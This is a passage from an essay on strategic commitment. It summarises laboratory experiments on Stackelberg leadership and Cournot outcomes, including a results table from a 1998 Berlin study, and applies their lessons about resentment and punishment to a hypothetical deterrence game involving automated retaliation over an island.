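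A would also be tempted to finish the system secretly, because it could then get the whole catch instead of half. B's main response would be to strike early, which it could do only if it noticed in time. The prime minister in Landis and Schwartzbach's example can safely offer mutual restraint because each side is sure to know the other's orders. A and B would instead need inspections that showed whether a system was active without showing B how to destroy it.

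### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

All this theory assumes that a follower plays its best response. Huck and colleagues tested Hamilton and Slutsky's model with 70 students in Berlin in November 1998. After each round, a computer randomly assigned the students new partners. Some students could choose any whole number of units from 3 to 15, and others could choose only 6, 8 or 12.

| | 13 possible outputs | 3 possible outputs |
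|---|---|---|
| Students and rounds | 30 students, 30 rounds | 40 students, 10 rounds |
| Decisions to commit early | 61 percent | 34 percent |
| Markets with one leader and a follower that took its best response | 5.4 percent | 5 percent |
| Markets with the Cournot outcome | 14.4 percent | 45 percent |
| Average earnings from committing to 12 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Average earnings from committing to 8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
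| Average earnings from waiting | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Many students were willing to commit, but few tried to take the leader's full advantage. In the larger game, only about one in ten early commitments was to 12 units. Students who made that commitment earned less on average than those who waited, although in theory they should have earned 72.

One reason was that followers punished leaders. In the smaller game, 27 leaders committed to 12 and faced a follower who had waited. Only 10 of those followers chose the best response, 6. Another 14 chose 8, which left the follower with 4 fewer points and the leader with 24 fewer than the best response would have. The other 3 chose 12, which left both players with nothing.

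Followers became harsher with experience. In the larger game, a follower's best response is to make about half a unit less for every extra unit the leader makes. For each extra unit, followers cut their output by only 0.15 of a unit during the first 15 rounds, and raised it by 0.44 in the last 15. One student committed to 12 in half of the rounds, then gave up and chose 8 in each of the last ten.

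In 21 of the 445 larger markets, both firms committed to a leader's output. This never happened in the smaller game, yet leadership was just as rare there, so Huck and colleagues conclude that such collisions cannot fully explain why leadership was rare. They think the students preferred equal outcomes to unequal ones.

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, offer another explanation, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. When people reason a realistic number of steps ahead, the model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria and predicts Cournot outcomes, with some first movers committing to more than 8 but less than 12. This fits the larger game, where 10 was almost as popular an early choice as 8. The model explains the punishment less well, because a follower who has seen the leader's output has nothing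 left to predict, though some followers might carelessly make a mistake that loses them only 4 points.

In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, a 2005 experiment by Fonseca, Huck and Normann, firms played Cournot even though their unequal costs gave them a reason to agree on a leader. In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, firms made binding announcements of when they would produce before choosing how much to produce. Theory predicts that both firms will choose the first period, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second.

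Experiments on contests give more mixed results. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than they would have if both players had chosen at the same time, and that underdogs often chose their best response. Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000), in *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking*, found that the second mover had the advantage in their contest, although theory predicted that the first mover would.

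### From markets to war

The market experiments resemble automated retaliation in that the software made every early choice final and showed it to the follower. Followers who resisted were therefore not doubting the commitment or hoping that the leader would back down. A credible commitment can still meet resistance if the other side resents it.

A follower who answered 12 with 12 gave up only 36 points, or 3.60 German marks if the computer later drew that round for payment, whereas B would lose ten times the value of the island in the deterrence game. Three followers out of 27 is 11 percent, slightly more than the 9 percent chance of war that A can accept, but the sample is too small and the loss too slight to estimate how governments would respond. By contrast, the British MPs who read about an automated nuclear threat became less willing to cross the line.

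In a market, a follower can also punish the leader mildly, by making 8 units instead of 6. Once A's rule is active, B can resist over the island only by staying below the trigger or accepting war. Outside that dispute, B has milder options, such as trade sanctions or closer ties with A's enemies. These would reduce what A gains from leading, but neither the deterrence game nor the market game includes them.

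Resentment would matter most if B doubted the rule. Like embarrassment at yielding, it means that a higher chance of retaliation is needed to deter B. If defying A is worth an extra 1 to B, as much as the island itself, the chance needed doubles from 1/11 to 2/11. A machine that retaliated one time in ten would no longer deter B, and neither would a bluff that B thought had a 10 percent chance of being real.
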